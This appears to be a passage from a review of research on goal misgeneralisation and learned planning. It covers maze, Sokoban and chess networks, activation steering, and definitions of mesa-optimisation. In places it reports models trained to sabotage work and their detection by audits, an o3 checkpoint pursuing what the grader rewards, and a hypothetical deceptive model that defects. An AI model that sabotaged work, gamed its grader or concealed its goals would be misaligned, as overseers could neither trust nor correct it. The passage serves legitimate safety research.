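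A more realistic audit shows how a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts can escape notice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. The sabotage carried over to other Anthropic tasks and, to a lesser extent, to programming tasks in a similar format, but generally no further. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five models correctly within two hours, although none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide from an audit. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models.

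## Evidence from inside the network: where a goal is represented

Most of the studies so far inferred goals from behaviour. Researchers can also look for a goal in the numbers a network computes while choosing an action, then change those numbers to see whether the agent pursues something else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a mouse-and-cheese agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. To its authors' knowledge, the paper was the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network, and several later studies of small agents build on it.

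Langosco's team had trained 15 maze networks, with the cheese confined to a top right-hand region that ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5 by 5 region. An agent that only ran to the corner would often miss cheese elsewhere in that region, so this network had to learn something about cheese to do well in training.

### When the cheese and the corner conflict

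The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at one square at most, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs with a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so it can fetch cheese from places where it never found any in training. This weakens the sceptic's argument that such agents fail only because they never learned the skill.

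The researchers then tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Three features of the maze proved useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The greater each of these was, the less likely the agent was to fetch the cheese. Together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is nearly two fifths fewer errors. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but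 in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, rather than a single wrong one. The regularity counts against a random choice between cheese and corner, but an agent with one fixed goal that gave some value to both would also weigh them by distance. The best evidence against such an agent is the effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, which shouldn't matter to it because only the number of steps delays a reward. This is also the least secure of the three effects. Straight-line distance and number of steps to the cheese are closely correlated (0.886). In a repeat of the analysis on 13 of the networks, greater straight-line distance made the agent less likely to fetch the cheese in nine, had no effect in three and made it more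 likely in one. The other two features each had an effect in the same direction in all 13.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined how strongly the corner attracts the agent in individual mazes. With no cheese present, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To check whether it simply preferred moving up, they tried a maze where the route to the corner began with a step to the left, and the agent went left with a probability of 96%. It seems to head for a place, unlike the CoinRun policy, which kept moving to the right, through the end wall. They also considered whether the agent went to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese, but when it started in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, it moved left towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%.

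Even "cheese or corner" is a simplification. In some mazes the agent goes to neither, or stops short of the corner.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network receives the maze as a 64-by-64-pixel image and passes it through 15 convolutional layers. Each of these layers slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, which records how strongly the filter responds at each place. These numbers are the network's activations, and they change with every new image, unlike its 3.5 million weights.

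In the first layer, Trim and Grayston found responses to walls, paths and corners, but no filter that obviously picked out the mouse or the cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and looked at how these activations changed. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and mostly negative values elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. They identified 11 such channels by eye.

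A channel that tracks the cheese may still have no effect on what the agent does. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) notes that a probe can reveal whether information is present but not whether the network uses it. In the robot-control model studied in *STAGE* (2026), a probe could read the robot's target from the model's activations, but copying in the activations for a different target had only a limited effect on the robot's actions in 100 test cases.

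That copying procedure is called activation patching, a common form of causal intervention. An experimenter runs the network on one input, copies some of its activations into a run on another input, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Mini and colleagues patched their 11 channels with values from other mazes. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, values from a maze with different walls but the same cheese location should not change the agent's move, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere often should.

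Across 200 mazes, patching the channels with activations from a maze with a different cheese location changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Patching from a maze with the same cheese location changed it in 11%, so the channels also affect the action in some way that does not depend on where the cheese is.

A broader measure gave weaker support. The researchers calculated the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

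| Where the cheese was in the other maze | Change from patching the cheese-tracking channels | Change from patching the random channels |
|---|---|---|
| In the same place | 0.88% | 0.60% |
| Anywhere | 1.26% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the others. But 0.88% is about 70% of 1.26%, so most of the disturbance occurs even when the cheese is in the same place. The researchers suspect that they picked unusually influential channels, and that averaging over every square hides large changes at a few important squares. The contrast is larger at decision squares, which supports the second explanation.

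### Steering the agent

If these channels guide the agent to the cheese, an experimenter should be able to redirect it by editing them. Mini and colleagues chose a part of the maze and set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5. They changed only this one activation out of 32,768 and did not retrain the network, yet the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen location.

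To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted each accessible square in turn. They then calculated a normalised path probability:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest route to the target, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step $i$. The formula takes the geometric mean over the steps so that long and short routes are comparable.

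In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean probability per move, over all targets, was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. An agent that made the right move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps would complete the route without a wrong or wasted move only 1.3% of the time. With 0.695 the figure would be 2.6%, so editing the extra channels would about double the chance of a perfect route, even though the means differ by only 0.048. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

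The edits worked best near the route from the start to the top right-hand corner. Further away they were less reliable, though they still made the agent more likely to reach the target. In a discussion of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's first write-up of the project, a team member guessed that steering would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for the bottom right. Similarly, the agent often ignores real cheese when it is far from the corner, which suggests that the edits act through the same mechanism as real cheese.

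The team also tried a cruder method, in which they recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activations at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

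### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

These edits may have changed the agent's belief about where the cheese is rather than what the agent wants. A reader of the first write-up raised this possibility, asking why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it could encode that belief instead. Channel 55 changes when somebody moves the cheese, as a belief about its location should. An agent that still wanted cheese but had the wrong idea of where it was would go to the wrong place, just as the edited agent did.

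The cheese vector fits this reading too. Subtracting it often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first, whereas a general desire for cheese should not depend on position. If the vector encodes "there is cheese here", it also makes sense that adding it has no effect when the agent can already see the cheese.

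The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a target that normally tracks the cheese. On this definition, a signal for the cheese's location is part of the motivation. They argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations. They also pointed out that editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze. They took this as a sign that the network has several cheese-seeking mechanisms, each active under slightly different conditions.

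This is a defensible use of the word, but the distinction matters in practice. The reader argued that editing beliefs would be an unreliable way to control a more capable agent, because how the agent acts on a false belief depends on its plans. The team agreed and said that this kind of control was not their main interest.

The distinction also affects how to classify a failure. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a Minecraft-playing agent, VPT, that attacked and often killed a villager standing still under the leaves of a tree. The paper classifies this as goal misgeneralisation, but it also explains that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. An agent that wants wood and makes that mistake has a problem with recognition, not with its goal.

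An experiment to separate belief from desire would have to change what the agent pursues without changing its information about the scene. For example, an agent could learn to approach cheese or avoid it, depending on a cue. Editing a signal for the cheese's location should then change which place the agent approaches or avoids, while editing a signal for desire should make it avoid the place it would have approached. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses a related design for robot models, copying activations between two episodes with the same scene but instructions to handle different objects. Both designs have a weakness, because the network also observes the cue or instruction, and the edit might change only its record of that observation.

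*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* proposes a way round this, in which only the reward changes. The project trains one agent in a small grid that always contains a blue key and a purple key, and every 15 rounds of training it switches between rewarding mainly the blue key and mainly the purple. By the end of most of these periods, the agent earned a reward of between 0.9 and 0.95, out of a possible total of about 1. The write-up reports only that this training worked. The planned next step is to compare saved copies of the network from the two kinds of period and, if possible, to transplant the part that makes an agent pursue blue keys. Both copies could be given the same observations, so any difference between them could not come from the scene.

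Two other projects have tried to change which target an agent pursues. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an agent had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. In a test maze where it could go straight to any of the four, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time.

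This edit contains no location, and the positions of the objects varied, so it cannot have worked by marking a place. The researcher's explanation suggests that the edit changed the agent's beliefs, although it looks like a change of desire. In this network, activations rise as the agent collects keys, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green one is next. The edited agent may therefore still have the same goal and be acting as though it already had the blue key.

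The agent also had no equivalent of the cheese channels. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, so channels like those in the cheese network may be found only in agents with one kind of target. The researcher cautions that such edits can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so they may work through a mechanism the network never uses by itself.

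*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* had less success with activations. It studied an agent with about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Probes trained on the agent's activations could predict its next achievement or the next item it would gather, but no better than probes trained on the raw observation. Attempts to steer the agent with the probes failed.

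Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. This is hard to describe as giving the agent a false belief, since the transplant does not alter what the agent observes. However, the researcher interprets the result as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, and the retraining may have created dispositions that the original agent never had.

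A goal could also be spread across many layers. That would fit a result from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested a language model in a grid world. Patching any one of the three layers tested never changed the model's move, but patching every layer at once always did.

### Channels that point to the corner

The cheese channels do not explain why the mouse so often goes to the corner. In a follow-up analysis of the same network, a researcher examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the output. The researcher made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and looked for the channels whose activity differed most between them. Activity in channel 121 was high mainly when the way to the cheese led up, and in channel 73 when it led right.

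These channels were reliable when the cheese was in the training region. When it was elsewhere, they often indicated the way to the corner. The table covers decision squares where the total activity of channel 73 was above 30:

| Cheese location | Agent went right, towards the cheese | Agent went right, towards the corner | Agent did not go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 0% | 2% |
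| Outside it | 33% | 65% | 2% |

The agent went right equally often in both cases, so the later layers seem to respond to the channel in the same way. What differs is the target that the channel indicates. (The researcher did not control for the fact that decision squares tend to be nearer the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.)

To test whether channel 121 influences the agent, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner. The agent's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. This confirms that high values in the channel push the agent upwards, but setting them to zero does not cure misgeneralisation. The agent starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so almost anything that discouraged it from going up might have helped. The same edit would probably do harm if the cheese were at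 the top left. The agent's decision also depends on more than a few channels. When the researcher set 16 important channels to zero in another maze, many of the agent's moves changed, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

These findings narrow down where the failure arises. About halfway through the network, it can still register cheese outside the training region, but by the last convolutional layer some channels indicate the way to the corner instead. Somewhere in between, the corner comes to outweigh the cheese. Nobody has traced that step, and the team wrote in the first write-up that they did not yet understand how the later layers use any of the cheese channels. The follow-up narrows the question of why the agent goes to the corner to why these channels respond to the way there, which is still unanswered.

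One critic predicted that even a slight change to the training would produce an agent that always went for the cheese. The other maze networks suggest that a larger change would be needed, since Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese region was quite large.

The follow-up's "wild guess" about the cause is that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and that training ended once the agent succeeded every time, before the old goal had disappeared. Brown and Young found that early goals persist through later training, which makes this plausible, although their agents had two separate training stages with different rewards. Researchers could test the guess on copies of the maze network saved during training. If it is right, the channels should indicate the way to the corner before they begin to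 indicate the way to the cheese.

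## Evidence from inside the network: learned planning

The maze agent's cheese channels affect where it goes, but this doesn't show that it searches for a route, because an agent could track a target and reach it through learned reactions. A mesa-optimiser, under the 2019 definition, has to run an internal search. The best-studied candidate is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### What counts as search

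To fit the 2019 definition, a network needs:

1. candidate plans, meaning that it represents more than one possible course of action, at least in part, before it acts;
2. a way to extend plans and reject them, which requires some knowledge of what each action would do;
3. an objective that ranks the plans;
4. causal control of action, meaning that the winning plan determines what the network does.

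The definition leaves the last requirement implicit, but a search that had no effect on a network's actions could not explain them.

A network can have a plan without having searched for it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. A commuter who follows a memorised route has a plan but does not search. If researchers can read a network's next twenty moves from its activations, they know that it has a plan, but not how it arrived at that plan.

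*A recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes a borderline case. The network fills in every dead end, then every passage that leads only to dead ends, until only the route between two points is left. Because this works for any two points, the post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer". But a maze without loops has only one route between two points, so the network never has to rank one route against another.

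### Sokoban and extra thinking time

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and 0.1 for every step.

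In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the game. FAR.AI researchers later trained and released their own copy. The network is recurrent, so it keeps some of its activations from one step to the next as a kind of memory. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one value for every square of the level. For each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. It has 1.29 million weights, about a third as many as the maze network.

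Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels if it had extra time at the start. An experimenter provides this time by presenting the opening position several times and ignoring the network's chosen moves, so that only its memory changes. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the effect, finding that six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

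The agent also walks in loops, apparently mainly to give the network more computation before it makes a move it cannot undo. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the work for a wider audience, describes an agent that starts a level by walking around "as if 'buying time'", even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

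Extra computation would help both a network that compares plans and one that gradually improves a single plan, so researchers had to read the plans themselves to find out more. Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the directions in which the agent and a box would later leave each square. Editing the activations that the probes relied on changed the agent's route in 200 simple handmade levels.

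Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult levels. Their box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to indicate a different direction for a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have got a box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without getting a box stuck.

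So the network has a plan that affects what it does. But the team found no sign that it considers several plans at once or assigns a value to each, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. This conclusion does not fit well with FAR.AI's announcement of the network, also called *Pacing Outside the Box*, which presented it as the first clear-cut example of a mesa-optimiser available for study.

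### How the network builds a route

The low-confidence conclusion came mostly from probes, which can read a plan but don't show how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) then examined the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores its plans in what they call path channels, each representing one direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Other path channels represent the agent's own movements in the same way.

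The network builds a route for a box in five stages:

1. It activates path channels near each box, in the directions the box might go, and near each target, in the directions from which a box might arrive.
2. It extends these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The small filters that do this, called kernels, mostly continue in a straight line. Weaker ones turn a corner by passing the signal to the channel for another direction.
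3. At walls and other obstacles, it puts negative values into the channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the path, which erases the last few squares and lets an alternative route emerge.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active.
5. It copies the box's route into the channels for the agent, which also work out how the agent can reach the box. A last group of channels picks out the agent's next move.

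In a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the box needs a push to the right on each of squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version of the process, the "box right" channel is first active at squares 1 and 5. One extension adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3, which joins the two fragments into a complete route.

The extension kernels encode partial knowledge of the rules, namely that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others for ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push a box right across a square and later push it down from that same square. Once the earlier push is over, the later one moves into the short-term channel.

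### Testing the mechanism

To check that path channels matter, the researchers removed the information that different groups of channels had stored from earlier steps:

| Channels without their stored information | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row compares groups of equal size, because the path channels outnumber the others. Losing the path channels still did about four times as much harm as losing the others. In a more direct test, the researchers edited the channels for box and agent movement to indicate a different direction, and the agent's action changed to match 88.1% of the time.

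The researchers also tested pruning and competition separately. In one level, the route back from the target ran into a wall, and the network dropped it for another. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, wherever a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Changing the sign stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers expected a lower figure in the short-term channels because negative values there also contribute to the competition between directions.

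In a level built to test competition between routes, two equally good routes were both active at first, then the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other. Without the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The mechanism also explains why the network fails on long routes. The network trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares, but it can play larger ones with its last few layers replaced. It solves long zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15, because the signal in the path channels fades as the route gets longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2, it could solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25, and the level that requires backtracking at up to 40 by 40.

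A toy calculation shows why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of the signal. After 15 squares, only $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5%, is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, and $0.96^{15}$ is about 54%. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal and any error in it grow with every square. The real network is more complicated, but it was also brittle at higher factors. At 1.4, its plan for a 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

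Four more networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. In the main network, this competition had emerged after 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

### Whether this is a mesa-optimiser

In one version of the paper, the researchers write that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The abstract of the published version describes the algorithm only as "planning-like" and does not mention mesa-optimisers. But in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still present the network as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", though one with only "sort of a value function".

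There is fairly good evidence for three of the four requirements. The network represents competing routes, it extends and prunes them using knowledge of how boxes move, and editing those routes redirects the agent. The evidence is weakest for the fourth requirement, the objective.

The researchers argue that the values in the path channels act as a value function, because they build up along promising routes, collapse along blocked ones and determine which route the network selects. This may explain why the earlier probes found no value for each plan, since a plan's value would be the strength of its own signal rather than a separate number.

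The signal measures something slightly different from the reward. The researchers gave the network a level with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and set its memory so that both were two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, incurring roughly 0.6 in extra step penalties. When they set the longer route to be three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore favours the route that connects first. Because it normally starts every route from scratch, a short route usually connects before a long one, so the signal and the reward rarely favour different routes.

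The network also doesn't seem to represent "boxes on targets are good" as a separate statement. Its routes lead to targets because the backward chains start there. The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, and on a strict reading this network falls short. On a looser reading, it qualifies because it consistently selects routes by how well they connect boxes to targets. The looser reading is more useful here because it still separates this network from one that merely reacts to what is in front of it, but the example does not settle the matter for anyone who holds to the strict one.

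The researchers also cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for reasons unrelated to the best solution. The researchers studied only one game and one type of network, whose repeated, local operations are well suited to spreading a route across a grid. Other types of network might solve the same problem differently.

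### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. Humans wrote the search program, so it would not count as a learned optimiser. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without it. The network is a transformer, the type of network that language models use, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words. It has about 109 million weights, and it chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

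The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. Each has one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should influence its choice of the first.

They tested this by patching in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would end, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

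This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally good. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compared the two. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, but could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

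More recent work complicates the fourth requirement, control of action. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have made at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final layer gave a different one. The look-ahead in these puzzles worked much as it did in the ones the network solved.

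Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The later layers increasingly favour safe play. When the researchers changed the activations in one late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

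The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the puzzles with a lost solution, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. The training objective also favoured the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the procedure that generates the network's training data, it put an average of 93.1% of the weight on that move. Caution that usually helps in ordinary games had apparently carried over to positions where it was a mistake. A researcher who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it determined the move would have wrongly predicted the network's choices in these positions.

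### In-context learning as optimisation

Other claims of learned optimisation concern in-context learning, a transformer's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers trained on simple regression problems do this by running an optimisation algorithm internally.

The argument rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose the input contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$. An ordinary way to fit a straight line through the origin is to choose a slope $W$ that makes the squared error small:

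$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i\, x$$

This is a sum over the examples, in which each $y_i$ is weighted in proportion to the product of $x_i$ and $x$. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, can compute this sum exactly, and more layers can carry out more steps. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and a new $x$ of 3, the result is $\frac{0.4}{2}(2 + 8) \times 3 = 6$, which is correct for the rule $y = 2x$.

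On this account, the transformer minimises the squared error, so it is a mesa-optimiser of a kind. But it improves a single estimate rather than choosing among alternatives, never computes the error itself, and takes no actions in an environment. Taufeeque and colleagues regard this as hardly agentic, so they offer the Sokoban network as a better example.

| Requirement | Sokoban network | Chess network | In-context regression |
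|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate plans | Yes, competing routes | Some evidence of two lines at once | No, a single estimate |
| Extension and rejection | Yes, with known kernels | Looks ahead, but nobody has identified how it rejects a line | Improves its estimate without rejecting alternatives |
| Ranking objective | Partly, through the strength of each route | Estimates who will win, but nobody has shown that this ranks the lines | Squared error, built into the update |
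| Causal control | Yes | Often, but later layers can override it | Yes, over a prediction |

### Planning towards the intended goal

A network can learn to plan without learning the wrong goal. The Sokoban network plans how to get boxes onto targets, which is what its designers wanted and what it was rewarded for. The only known mismatch is its choice of the longer route. The researchers produced this by setting the network's memory by hand, and they consider it benign. The network is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can produce internal planning, but not that the planning will serve an unintended goal.

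This kind of analysis could still help test for a misgeneralised goal. Researchers could train the same kind of network on levels where every target is next to a marker, such as a coloured tile, then move the tiles away from the targets. If the backward chains started from the tiles, the network would be a planner with a misgeneralised goal, and researchers could see this in its path channels before it pushed any boxes.

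## Where behavioural and mechanistic definitions agree and part

A Sokoban planner that skilfully pushed boxes to coloured tiles instead of targets would be misaligned on any definition. An observer could see the wrong behaviour, and a researcher who read its path channels could see a search aimed at the tiles. Researchers have not demonstrated both skilled misbehaviour and a misdirected search in any of the systems described so far, so it matters what each kind of definition implies when only one is present.

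*Risks from Learned Optimization* separates the question of when a trained model will be an optimiser from the question of what objective it will have if it is one. A behavioural definition lets researchers ask about the objective of any system, optimiser or not, whereas under a mechanistic definition a system has an objective only if it runs a search that uses one.

### Four systems under both definitions

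| System | Does it skilfully pursue an unintended goal? | Is there evidence of internal search? | Most useful description for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Yes, when the coin moves | No | "Move right" |
| Sokoban planner | No, apart from a harmless preference in an artificial test | Yes, though its objective is only partly explicit | Its goal, plus the mechanism that explains where it fails |
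| Late o3 checkpoint | Yes, when it believes the grader and the developers disagree | Only in its written reasoning | "Do what the grader rewards" |
| Hypothetical deceptive model | Not in any test | Yes, by assumption | Its hidden objective, if anyone can find it |

The behavioural definition is more useful for the CoinRun agent, because describing its goal as "move right" predicts where it will go. Inner alignment in the narrow sense may not apply to the agent at all, since nobody has found a search in its network, and knowing this doesn't help anyone who wants the agent to get the coin.

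The Sokoban planner has the goal its designers intended, so it is not a failure under any behavioural definition. On a loose reading of the mechanistic definition, it is an aligned mesa-optimiser. The two definitions agree about its goal, but knowing the mechanism allows extra predictions. The fading signal in the network's path channels explains why it fails on long zig-zag routes and why multiplying some of its weights by 1.2 helps, neither of which can be explained by its goal of putting boxes on targets.

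The behavioural definitions differ on how to classify a reward-seeking model. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, in which a model scores poorly on the training reward, from reward misspecification, in which it behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly. A reward-seeker that exploits a faulty grader scores highly, so under their definition this is reward misspecification. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by the intended goal. If the reward was correct in training, and the model could have done what its developers wanted, the same behaviour would count as goal misgeneralisation under their definition.

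The description "it does what it believes the grader rewards" is more useful for prediction than the label, and it fits what the late o3 checkpoint did in both versions of the promise test. In its written reasoning, the checkpoint sometimes compared its options by how the grader would score them. That resembles a search with an explicit criterion, but the 2019 definition was about computation inside a network, and it is unclear whether reasoning in text should count.

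The deceptive model is hypothetical. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late-2025 essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most language models of the time as "pretty well aligned". If a deceptive model did exist, it would count as aligned under every behavioural definition until it defected, because up to that point its reward would never be low and its behaviour would always fit the intended goal. Under the mechanistic definition, it would be misaligned from the start. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) classifies deceptive alignment as an inner alignment problem.

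That verdict is more useful, if someone can reach it. Three of the four teams in the auditing experiment found the concealed objective, but researchers had planted it.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Most of these verdicts are yes or no, although a system can pursue a goal more or less consistently. The agents-and-devices test gives a probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, in the kind of step-by-step environment used in reinforcement learning, it is

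$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log\frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here $d_t$ is the agent's decision in state $s_t$, and $n$ is the number of options. The policy $\pi_\beta$ models an agent that pursues $U$ with reliability $\beta$. It chooses at random when $\beta$ is 0 and approaches always picking the best option as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The calculation uses whichever $\beta$ fits the real agent best, so an agent does not have to be perfect to get a high score. $\pi_\beta$ is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond its goal.

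In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model also picks the cheese 80% of the time, which gives an average log-probability of

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

A coin flip would give $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

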